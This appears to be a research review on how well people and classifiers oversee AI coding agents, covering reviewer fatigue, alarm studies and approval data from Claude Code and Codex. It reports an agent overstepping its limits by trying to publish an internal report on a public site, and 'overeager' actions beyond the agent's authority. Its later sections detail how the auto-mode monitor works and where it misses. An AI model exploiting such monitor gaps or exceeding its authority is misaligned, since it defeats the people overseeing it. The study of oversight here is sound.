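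Designers of cockpits and control rooms faced this problem long before AI agents. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an alarm and its operator as two detectors that receive partly overlapping, noisy evidence. They showed that the setting designers usually chose, which gave the alarm its own best balance of detections and false alarms, is not the best one for the alarm and the operator together, and that designers could gain a lot by taking the operator's workload into account.

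### Overload without tiredness

A reviewer's performance can decline under load even if she never tires. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI-drafted work while new tasks keep arriving. Time spent on one draft delays every task behind it. Other things being equal, the average wait is proportional to the share of the team's capacity in use divided by the share left free. The wait is therefore nine times as long at 90% of capacity as at 50%, and 19 times as long at 95%.

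Careful checking therefore delays the most drafts when the queue is longest. The efficient response is for the reviewer to check only the drafts that look riskiest and to spend less time on each. In effect, she applies a second threshold to the drafts the system sends her and raises it as the queue grows. Some of the errors she lets through later need repair, which lengthens the queue again.

A reviewer who rushes because her queue is too long would do better work as soon as the queue was shortened, but a break wouldn't help her. Her approval records could look the same as an exhausted reviewer's, so a company that sees approvals speeding up can't tell from that alone whether it needs rest breaks or more staff.

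### Capacity limits and fatigue curves

Learning to defer is a family of methods in which an AI system learns which cases to hand to a person by estimating whether it or the person is more likely to get each one right. Most of these methods assume that the person has unlimited time and stays equally accurate all day.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that reviewers have unlimited time. Its method, DeCCaF, assigns suspicious bank-account applications to fraud analysts. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch at once to minimize the expected cost of errors while keeping every analyst within a quota. Without quotas, an analyst who was better than everyone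 else would get every case.

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts on a public set of a million synthetic applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent. They created six scenarios by varying the number of alerts and the relative cost of the two kinds of error. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It beat the main rival method in five scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning cases at random. Its practical advantage is that it can learn from records with only one analyst's decision per case, which is usually all an organisation has.

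In DeCCaF, an analyst's error rate is the same on the last case of the quota as on the first. A manager has to choose the quota, and the method can't show when it is too high.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models human accuracy as dependent on workload. Its system, FALCON, decides whether the person should take the next case based on the case itself and how many the person has already handled in the session. Under the assumed accuracy curve, the person improves during a short warm-up, then declines at an increasing rate before levelling off. In one set of tests, the simulated people started at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100% and fell towards 40% to 50%. FALCON learned by trial and error to get as many cases right as possible while sending the person an agreed share of them.

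Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image collections, including photographs of everyday objects and slides of colon tissue. They scored each method by its average accuracy over all possible divisions of work between person and machine. FALCON beat the best rival on every collection, by 0.9 to 3 points. On the everyday objects, when they trained each method for a particular pattern of fatigue, FALCON's lead was 0.8 points with people who hardly tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5 with rapid fatigue. Dividing the work beat both the person alone and the machine alone when people tired, but was no better than leaving it all to the better of the two when they hardly tired.

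The growing lead suggests that FALCON benefits from tracking fatigue, but the test favoured it. The simulated people followed the kind of fatigue curve that its designers had assumed, and every case tired them equally. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test with a curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON led again, but the people, now classifying colon slides, were still simulated. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people tire differently and that hard cases probably tire them more.

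### Turan's model of agent approvals

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies these ideas to AI agents that write software and run commands. Turan labelled each of 125 agent actions as safe, needing approval or needing to be blocked, and chose many of them because they were hard to judge. The table gives the penalty for each decision, assuming a reliable reviewer.

| Label | Actions | Cost of letting one run | Cost of referring one |
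|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

Fixed rules score the clear cases for risk from 0 to 100, and a language model scores the rest. The system refers every action that scores at or above a threshold to a reviewer. With a reliable reviewer, referring everything gives a total loss of 73, and letting everything run gives 1,810. All 42 needless referrals together add less loss than letting through one action that the reviewer should block, so allowing anything automatically would require an excellent classifier. Turan's classifier wasn't good enough, and the policy with the lowest loss was to refer almost everything.

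Turan then lets the reviewer tire. The chance that she catches a dangerous action at her n-th review is

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity C).

If the reviewer's capacity C is 25, her reliability is 1 at the 25th review. At the 45th she is 20 reviews past capacity, so her reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 20, or 0.6. At the 65th it reaches 0.2 and stays there. If she has to review all 125 actions, she has a one-in-five chance of noticing a danger in each of the last 60.

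Turan tried different thresholds at three capacities and measured the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the system allowed them or because the reviewer missed them.

| Capacity C | Best referral rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when referring everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

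At each capacity, referring every action to the reviewer let through 13 to 17 percentage points more of the dangerous actions than the best setting did. The best setting still sent her far more than her capacity, with 80 actions at C = 10, because even at her worst she caught a fifth of the dangerous actions she read, while nobody caught the ones the system allowed.

The result depends on the order in which the reviewer reads the actions. In Turan's formula, a harmless action does damage only if she reads it before a dangerous one. If she started with the highest risk scores, lowering the threshold would add actions only to the end of her list. She would catch some more dangerous actions without any effect on her earlier reviews, so referring everything would let the least danger through. A reviewer can sort a log of finished actions this way, but she has to take approval prompts as they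 come while the agent works. The warning about too many referrals therefore applies mainly to approval prompts.

The formula also omits an important factor, recovery. For the company's week, with a capacity of 25 and the dangerous actions spread evenly, it predicts that the engineer stops about eight at the high threshold and four at the low one. If she divides the reading over five days and recovers completely each night, she stops all 16 at the high threshold and about seven at the low one.

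Turan acknowledges the main weakness, which is that the decline is an assumption. The best rate falls below 100% because the formula makes the reviewer worse over time, so the simulation isn't evidence that people behave this way. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas people in an experiment by Anthropic blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

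The figures of 64% and 72% don't carry over to ordinary work either. Two thirds of Turan's actions count as dangerous, compared with one in 500 of the company's. The dangerous group includes the 52 that only need approval, and a careful reviewer might rightly allow some of those. One person labelled all 125 actions, and that is too few to find the best rate precisely.

Turan tested how far opinions about risk differ by having three personas label the same actions. A language model played all three, with instructions to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. One called 45 actions safe and another called 87 safe. Different instructions would likely produce different labels, so the score is weak evidence of how much human engineers would disagree.

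The model shows that more referrals can reduce safety under plausible conditions, and that a company can't rule this out by testing its classifier alone. Someone could also overload a reviewer on purpose, so an estimate based on a normal week may be too optimistic.

### Data for a real fatigue curve

Turan proposes a study that would fit the reliability formula to real reviewers. For each decision, the study would need to record the time, the number of decisions since the last break and the length of that break, and establish afterwards whether the action was dangerous. The data would have to include harmless actions that reviewers refused, because without them nobody could distinguish a reviewer who has become less able to spot danger from one who has become more willing to approve.

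Data of this quality exist for breast cancer screening, and they don't show the expected decline. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed 360 experts' readings of mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers the experts found did not change measurably across 200 consecutive cases. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

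Several features of the study help distinguish fatigue from other explanations. The screening software recorded the time of every decision, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could identify breaks. In half of the original trial, the two experts who read each batch went through it in opposite orders, so harder cases at one end couldn't explain the pattern. Cancers that appeared within three years counted as possible misses. The researchers also compared sessions of similar length, in case experts who chose long sessions differed from the rest.

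Mammogram readers set their own pace and take breaks when they like, and the image stays on the screen until they decide. An engineer whose agent interrupts her during other work has less control, so the English result may not apply to her. The evidence from screening is also mixed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists in which the number of cancers found fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, though the study didn't count missed cancers. Both results are far from the 12-point drop that Zhang and colleagues borrowed for FALCON.

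The English data are also evidence against using review speed as a substitute for measuring outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for users who disagree with an agent less and less. Both signs are easy to measure and could help locate problems. But the mammogram readers' average time per case fell by a quarter, from 74 to 55 seconds, and they called back fewer women, without finding a smaller share of the cancers. An alarm based on either sign would have flagged these experts even though they were doing well.

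For agent approvals, researchers would ideally randomly assign reviewers different numbers of alerts, because busy weeks may also bring harder or more dangerous actions. Estimating a catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 dangerous cases. At the low threshold in the example, where 2% of alerts are real, each point on the curve would require more than 5,000 alerts. Adding harmless test cases that only look dangerous, as airports do with simulated weapons in baggage scans, would supply enough cases much sooner. But the reviewer would then see apparent danger more often than in her normal work, which could change how carefully she looks.

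## Laboratory experiments on alarms and long watches

Turan's model and FALCON both assume that a reviewer's accuracy depends on how many cases she has handled. Psychologists have studied people on watch since the 1940s, and their experiments show that people also miss more when dangerous cases are rare or when a machine has worked well for a long time. People also respond less to alarms that are usually false. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another.

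### Watching a clock

During the Second World War, radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to pay attention, but they missed more and more blips as a watch went on. *Workload Transition*, a National Academies Press book, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

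In Mackworth's 1948 clock test, people watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps and looked for an occasional double step. Noyes, in a short history of this research, writes that people typically detected fewer double steps the longer they watched, and took longer to detect them. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It can't come from distrust of false alarms, because the clock test has no alarms. Shorter sessions, breaks and feedback improved people's performance, and amphetamines improved it for a while.

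A double step lasts only a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts such signals with medical scans, which stay on the screen until the expert moves on. That difference may help explain why the English mammogram readers showed no measurable decline. An approval prompt also waits for an answer, but an engineer watching an agent's log scroll past is in a position closer to that of Mackworth's participants.

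### Searching for rare targets

People can also miss a target that stays in view, and they miss more when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this low-prevalence effect with simulated baggage scans. The miss rate was four times as high when 1% of scans contained a target as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the effect in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for road hazards.

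For someone who reads alerts, the prevalence of targets is the precision of the alerts. Lowering the company's threshold lengthens the engineer's queue and cuts precision from 14% to 2%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that lower prevalence alone has raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40%. If the engineer missed 10% of dangerous actions at the high threshold and 30% at the low one, she would stop about 14 and 13 a week respectively, so the low threshold would lose its advantage even if she never tired. The change from 14% to 2% may have a smaller effect, though, because the experiments usually compare rare targets with targets that appear half of the time.

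Most of the research attributes the effect to a shift in the criterion. People demand more evidence before they report a target, while their ability to tell targets from harmless items hardly changes. As a result, they miss more targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

Feedback seems to drive much of this shift. Caruso and colleagues collected 62 comparisons from 29 publications to study its role. In experiments they describe, people looking for immature blood cells or road hazards became more reluctant to report rare targets if they learned after each answer whether it was right, but not if they received no feedback. People probably learn that targets are rare from a long run of correct "nothing there" answers. Feedback that keeps someone alert on Mackworth's clock can therefore make them worse at searching for rare targets. An engineer may likewise learn that problems are rare from hundreds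 of approvals after which nothing goes wrong.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches of rare targets without feedback, and it also increased false alarms. This result gives some support for planting test cases among an engineer's approval prompts, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people read each scan.

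Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They analysed data from 60 people who searched for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, online and without feedback. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After one in four displays, the program asked whether the person had just been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. A statistical model that included mind wandering but not target rarity predicted misses at least as well as models that included both. Models without mind wandering did far worse.

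Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind wandering accounts for most of the low-prevalence effect. The evidence that mind wandering affects misses is stronger than the evidence that rare targets cause mind wandering, because the best-fitting model did not need to assume that rare targets increase it. Low motivation could also have produced both the wandering and the misses. The choice of remedy depends on the explanation, since breaks should help a reviewer whose mind wanders but would do little for one who has learned to expect harmless cases.

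### Supervising a machine that seldom fails

Many supervisors have their own work to do while a machine runs. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied this arrangement with simulated flight tasks. Participants did some tasks by hand while automation monitored a system, and they had to notice when the automation failed. They missed more failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Parasuraman and colleagues called the first result the earliest experimental evidence of "complacency", in which people check a machine too little because it has been working well.

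The difference between the two results suggests that complacency depends on how people divide their attention. An engineer who writes her own code while an agent works is more at risk of complacency than a colleague whose only job is to watch it, although Mackworth's results suggest that the colleague shouldn't watch for too long. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Giving the task back to the person from time to time does help, according to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*.

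A supervisor who notices a failure still has to take over. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules, and then had the system fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason was that automation had changed people from active to passive processors of information. The amount of control people kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

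This is an argument for active supervision if the person does part of the thinking, for example by choosing a route and comparing it with the system's suggestion. An approval prompt doesn't by itself protect an engineer from the same loss of awareness, because she can click "allow" without thinking about the request.

### The cry-wolf effect

False alarms create a different problem, in which people hear the alarm but decide not to act. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz used threats of electric shock to study this cry-wolf effect, including how false alarms affected both people's fear and their protective behaviour. In one version he describes, participants received three successive warnings over three minutes and could protect themselves at any time before the shock. Most of those who did so acted right after the first warning.

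In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, for example answering roughly three quarters of the alarms when three quarters were genuine. The other 10% answered all or none. Bliss's 1993 dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, studied a group of the same size and reported that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on response rates.

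Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. If 75% are real and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. A person who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time, because she ignores a quarter of the real alarms and still answers three quarters of the false ones.

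Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, investigated why people ignore alarms. In four experiments, 256 participants ran a simulated chemical plant where an alarm flagged 80% of the bad containers and 40% of the good ones. They varied only the base rate of bad containers, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real. Participants practised with feedback and then saw the alarm's exact record. The table shows what people usually did with the least precise alarm.

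| Experiment | People | Could they check an alarm? | Usual response when 10% of alarms were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | Ignore it |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Check it |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Check it |
| 4 | 60 | Yes, but with an additional task to do | Ignore it |

In the first experiment, people in the 10% group ended up answering about 16% of alarms, while those in the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of them. Most individuals did not match probabilities, although the average rates in the lower groups looked as if they did. Across all groups, 35 of the 56 people either answered or ignored at least nine alarms in ten, a far larger share than the 10% of Bliss's students who went to an extreme. In the groups whose alarms were right half of the time or less, 16 of 35 people ignored more than 90% of their alarms. Participants lost the same number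 of points for a miss as for a false alarm, so ignoring an alarm that was usually false earned more points and left more time for the other task.

When people could check an alarm before answering it, the cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Nobody in the 10% or 30% groups ignored 90% of the alarms, even though each check interrupted their other work. People in the 10% group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% in the 70% group, where people more often trusted the alarm without checking. Because of the extra checking, people in the three groups with the least precise alarms completed about 61 orders in their other task, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

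Nearly doubling the time for a check had little effect on how people responded to alarms, but adding another task had more. In the fourth experiment, people in the 10% group again ignored most of the alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Those in the 30% group still usually checked. These results suggest that an engineer's other work may affect how she handles an agent's alerts more than a few extra seconds per alert, and that each alert should include the evidence she needs to judge it.

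### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

An alarm system can affect people even when it is silent. Joachim Meyer distinguished between compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (taking no action while there is no alarm). An engineer supervising an AI agent complies if she stops a command when an alert appears, and relies on the system if she does her own work until then. In theory, compliance should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on how often nothing is wrong when there is no alarm. False alarms should therefore make her less willing to act on an alert, but should not make her check the agent when there is no alert.

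Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* that false alarms damaged both compliance and reliance. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target in position while watching a gauge for failures. Reading the gauge took mental arithmetic. The main test had 80 trials of 30 seconds each, and half of them included a failure. One group had no alarm, and the other three had alarms with different error patterns.

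| Alarm | False alarms | Missed failures | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

The false-alarm group took more than twice as long to report failures as people with no alarm. They still responded to 93% of the real alarms, so they seem to have double-checked the gauge rather than ignored the warnings. They also wrongly agreed with about a third of the false alarms. The group with the miss-prone alarm responded to real alarms as quickly as the group with the perfect one, so the misses had not reduced compliance.

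Dixon and colleagues measured reliance by how well people tracked the target before any alarm or failure occurred. The false-alarm group tracked worse than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were watching the gauge instead of leaving it to the alarm. The false-alarm group also tracked worse than the miss-prone group, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Distrust is only one possible explanation for this. The false-alarm system sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, so participants could expect to need the gauge almost every time and may have looked at it early to prepare. Dixon and colleagues consider this but point out that preparation should have made people faster, not slower. They also suggest that frequent sounds may have disrupted the tracking, and that an experiment with equal numbers of alarms could test this.

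The results of Manzey and colleagues fit Meyer's theory better. In their first experiment, three groups had alarm systems whose silences were right at least 86% of the time. Everyone in those groups relied on the silences almost completely, although between half and nine tenths of the alarms were false. In the second experiment, where people could check, the share of silences they checked rose from zero to about 40% when a few extra misses lowered the share of correct silences from 98% to 93%. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler tested the theory directly in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, and Manzey and colleagues count that paper's results among the evidence against complete independence.

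It is also uncertain whether false alarms generally do more harm than misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested air traffic alerts and found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved performance. A moderate number of false alarms may be worthwhile when the alternative is more misses. Dixon's participants, by contrast, faced a system that sounded nearly all the time.

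### When an aid is worse than none

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled experiments that compared imperfect aids with no aid, and estimated that people do better without an aid if it is correct less than about 70% of the time. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more rigorously for the American aviation regulator, using 12 studies. They estimated the threshold at 65%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. They found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and its effect on performance, so they couldn't set a minimum for precision.

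Even a precise crossover would be hard to apply to rare dangers, because the percentage correct includes every harmless case that raises no alert. Rein and colleagues found this problem in software that warns air traffic controllers about possible conflicts between aircraft. The software exceeded 65% when they counted all the cases where it correctly raised no alert, and fell below 65% when they counted none of them. In the company's week, the classifier is right about 90% of actions at the low threshold and 99% at the high one, although most of its alerts are false at both. A classifier that never raised an alert would be right 99.8% of the time. Both thresholds and the classifier that never raised an alert would pass a 70% test, so the test doesn't help in choosing a threshold for an agent.

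### Tiredness, habituation and reasonable discounting

The term "alert fatigue" covers at least three causes. A reviewer may be tired. She may have habituated, meaning her response to a repeated stimulus has weakened whether or not the stimulus is informative. Or she may have worked out that most alerts are false and decided to spend her time elsewhere. Any of these could explain Anthropic's finding that people blocked fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts.

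Mackworth's clock test comes closest to isolating the effect of tiredness. The task had no alarms to distrust, yet detection fell over time and improved with breaks. The test can't separate tiredness from boredom, but shorter watches, regular breaks and a change of task should help with both.

The first two experiments by Manzey and colleagues are the best evidence for reasonable discounting. Every group worked for the same length of time with an equally sensitive alarm, and people's response depended on the share of alarms that were real. Once people could check the alarms, almost nobody ignored them. If they had been too tired to respond, the option of extra work would hardly have helped. A break won't help someone who ignores alerts because she correctly believes that most are false. Her employer needs to make the alerts more precise, make them easier to check, or give her less other work.

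None of these experiments isolates habituation, but the chemical plant offers a partial test. Given the alarm's error rates, people in the 90% group must have seen about 73 alarms for every 100 containers, and people in the 10% group about 42. If repetition alone had dulled their response, the 90% group should have ignored the most alarms, but it ignored the fewest. In the second experiment, people also ignored fewer alarms in the second half than in the first. This is evidence against rapid habituation, though the two halves of the first experiment lasted only about 13 minutes each, and habituation could develop over weeks.

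A proper test would keep precision and working time constant and vary only the number of alerts. Once people's responses weakened, the experimenter could change the alert's sound or appearance. A recovery would point to habituation, because the new alert would be no more likely to be real than the old one. If habituation were the cause, varying the look of an approval prompt or removing repeated prompts should help. But a reviewer who had discounted the alerts for good reason would soon discount the new version too.

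### Students, short sessions and small stakes

Most participants in the alarm experiments were students. This matters less for complacency and the low-prevalence effect, which researchers have also found in professionals. But students with an hour's experience of a chemical plant may respond to its alarms differently from people who have worked with the same system for years. Hospital alert records are a better source on how experienced people respond.

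The sessions were also short and full of events. Dixon's students completed 40 minutes of test trials, half of which included a failure, and Manzey's participants saw a new container about every ten seconds. An engineer supervising an AI agent may go weeks without seeing a dangerous command. Manzey's participants also knew exactly how often their alarm was right, whereas users of AI agents seldom know this and may never find out about a miss.

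The largest difference is in the stakes. Participants in Manzey's first experiment received €7 and could earn up to €8 more. They lost two points for a wrong decision, whether it was a miss or a false alarm, so ignoring an alarm with 10% precision was reasonable. If a miss costs a company as much as 500 reviews, ignoring such an alarm costs it as much as 50 reviews on average, and the company would want its engineer to check every one. She may not want to, because each check takes her own time while the company bears most of the cost of a miss.

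Higher stakes might make a reviewer more careful, but probably not enough to cancel the effect of targets being rare. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. When rewards and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect.

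## Usage records and surveys from AI coding agents

Unlike most participants in the alarm experiments, programmers who use coding agents are doing their own jobs, and a command they wrongly approve can destroy their work. The companies that make these agents can count how often users approve, refuse and interrupt, but usually can't tell how often those decisions were right.

### What a 97% approval rate can mean

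In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its approval prompts. In August it put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving by reflex. The share of refusals had more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, but the agent may also have made fewer bad requests as its models improved. Anthropic also introduced auto mode in March, and users who kept approving by hand may differ from those who switched. Its announcements don't explain how it calculated either figure.

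A reviewer who never made a mistake would also approve nearly everything. If one request in 500 is dangerous, as in the company's week, and she refuses only those, she approves 99.8% of requests. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 requests in every 1,000, of which at most two can be dangerous. They must refuse the rest for other reasons, such as a command that would work but isn't what they wanted. An engineer who refuses both dangerous commands and 28 unwanted ones has the same approval rate as one who refuses 30 unwanted commands and approves both dangerous ones.

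OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send its requests to a second AI model instead of a person. That model approves about 99% of them, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). So a reviewer can have a very high approval rate without being tired. The figure doesn't show how many requests a careful Claude Code user would approve, because Codex and Claude Code ask about different things.

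Anthropic contrasts the 97% approval rate with how users respond when Claude Code presents a plan for a task. Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't simply agree to everything the agent proposes. But a plan gives users much more to object to than a single command does, and rejecting one early is an easy way to redirect the agent. Some of the gap between 39% and 3% would therefore remain even if users read plans and commands with equal care.

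A test with planted dangers, such as the one Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers, can show whether users are inattentive, but ordinary usage records can't.

### Users who stop the prompts

Claude Code users can write standing rules that approve a type of shell command in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete or upload files. Anthropic's wording is unclear about whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with a practically unlimited rule could be about 48% or about 24%.

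About 62% of users had at some point either switched off all prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

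A broad rule can do more damage than a careless approval, because clicking "allow" by mistake lets one command through, while a rule allowing all Python programs lets every later one run without a prompt. The 97% approval rate covers only requests that still reach a person. Users probably write most of their rules for commands they consider routine, so the remaining requests should be riskier on average and the approval rate should fall, but it rose.

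The settings show that many users wanted fewer interruptions, but not that they had stopped reading the prompts before turning them off. Some had good reasons to do so. A programmer who runs an agent on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it risks little by letting it act without approval.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. More experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns.

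Experienced users therefore seem to move from active to passive supervision, letting the agent work and stepping in to redirect it instead of approving each action. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that these users are still monitoring the agent, and argues that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

However, the two trends may not describe the same people, because both are averages over all users with a given amount of experience. Suppose experienced users interrupt 13% of turns in the 60% of sessions with prompts and 3% in the 40% without. If the sessions are equally long, the average is still 9%, but the people who switched off the prompts are hardly watching. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish separate interruption rates for sessions with and without prompts.

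The increase may also overstate how much more often people object. A user who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, which presumably doesn't count as an interruption, but once the prompts are off, she has to interrupt to make the same objection. Anthropic also suggests that some people may only have been changing a default setting, manual approval, that never suited them, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The most experienced group was unusual, because the comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and reaching 750 sessions by mid-February took about five sessions a day.

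Most interruptions have little to do with safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. A correction can prevent harm, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how often that happens.

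Turn length also makes it hard to supervise an agent by watching it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little chance to notice a bad command before it runs. The longest turns, one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September and early January. A user who watched all of one of those would face much the same task as Mackworth's participants.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did this more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval before an action in only 11%. Because the agent starts this form of active supervision, it works only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. The overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in coding agents suggests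 that the agent will often fail to ask.

The pattern is similar at companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, where people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude also classified these actions, and it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits.

### How auto mode reviews an action

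In auto mode, the classifier doesn't review file reads, which change nothing, or edits to files inside the project, which the user can later inspect and undo. According to Anthropic, it also doesn't review commands allowed by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode ignores broad rules, including those that allow all Python programs, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier.

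Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, along with the files and web pages the agent has read. When Anthropic included all of this, the classifier did worse on "overeager" actions, in which the agent exceeds its authority while trying to help. When the classifier saw only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

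If the fast filter's one-word verdict is to block, the same model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step. It checks the action against more than twenty rules, including rules against irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside the company and switching off logs. It then checks whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised the action. Its instructions require it to judge what a command would do, so if an agent writes and runs a script, the classifier has to evaluate the script.

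Anthropic describes an incident in its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the public upload and asked the user what to do next.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running without a user interface, it shuts down instead. This limit stops an agent that is blocked repeatedly, but a dangerous action could still get through before the agent reaches it. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, an agent that tried three would get at least one through 43% of the time. The classifier probably gives similar verdicts on similar attempts, so the real figure could be lower or higher for a particular kind of action.

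### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on real overeager actions and on invented attempts to leak data.

| Check | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter flags, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones. If the company's engineer read everything the filter flags instead, she would see two more of the week's 20 dangerous actions, with about 390 extra reviews for each. That would be worthwhile if preventing a miss were worth 500 reviews and she stayed reliable, but it would take her another 27 hours a week.

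The limit of 20 blocks helps explain why auto mode uses the less cautious setting, even though a false alarm usually just makes the agent retry and the cost rule favors a more cautious threshold when false alarms do less harm. With an 8.5% false-alarm rate, a session would reach the limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at 0.4%. With a cautious classifier, long tasks would keep returning to the user, who would face the prompts that auto mode was meant to replace.

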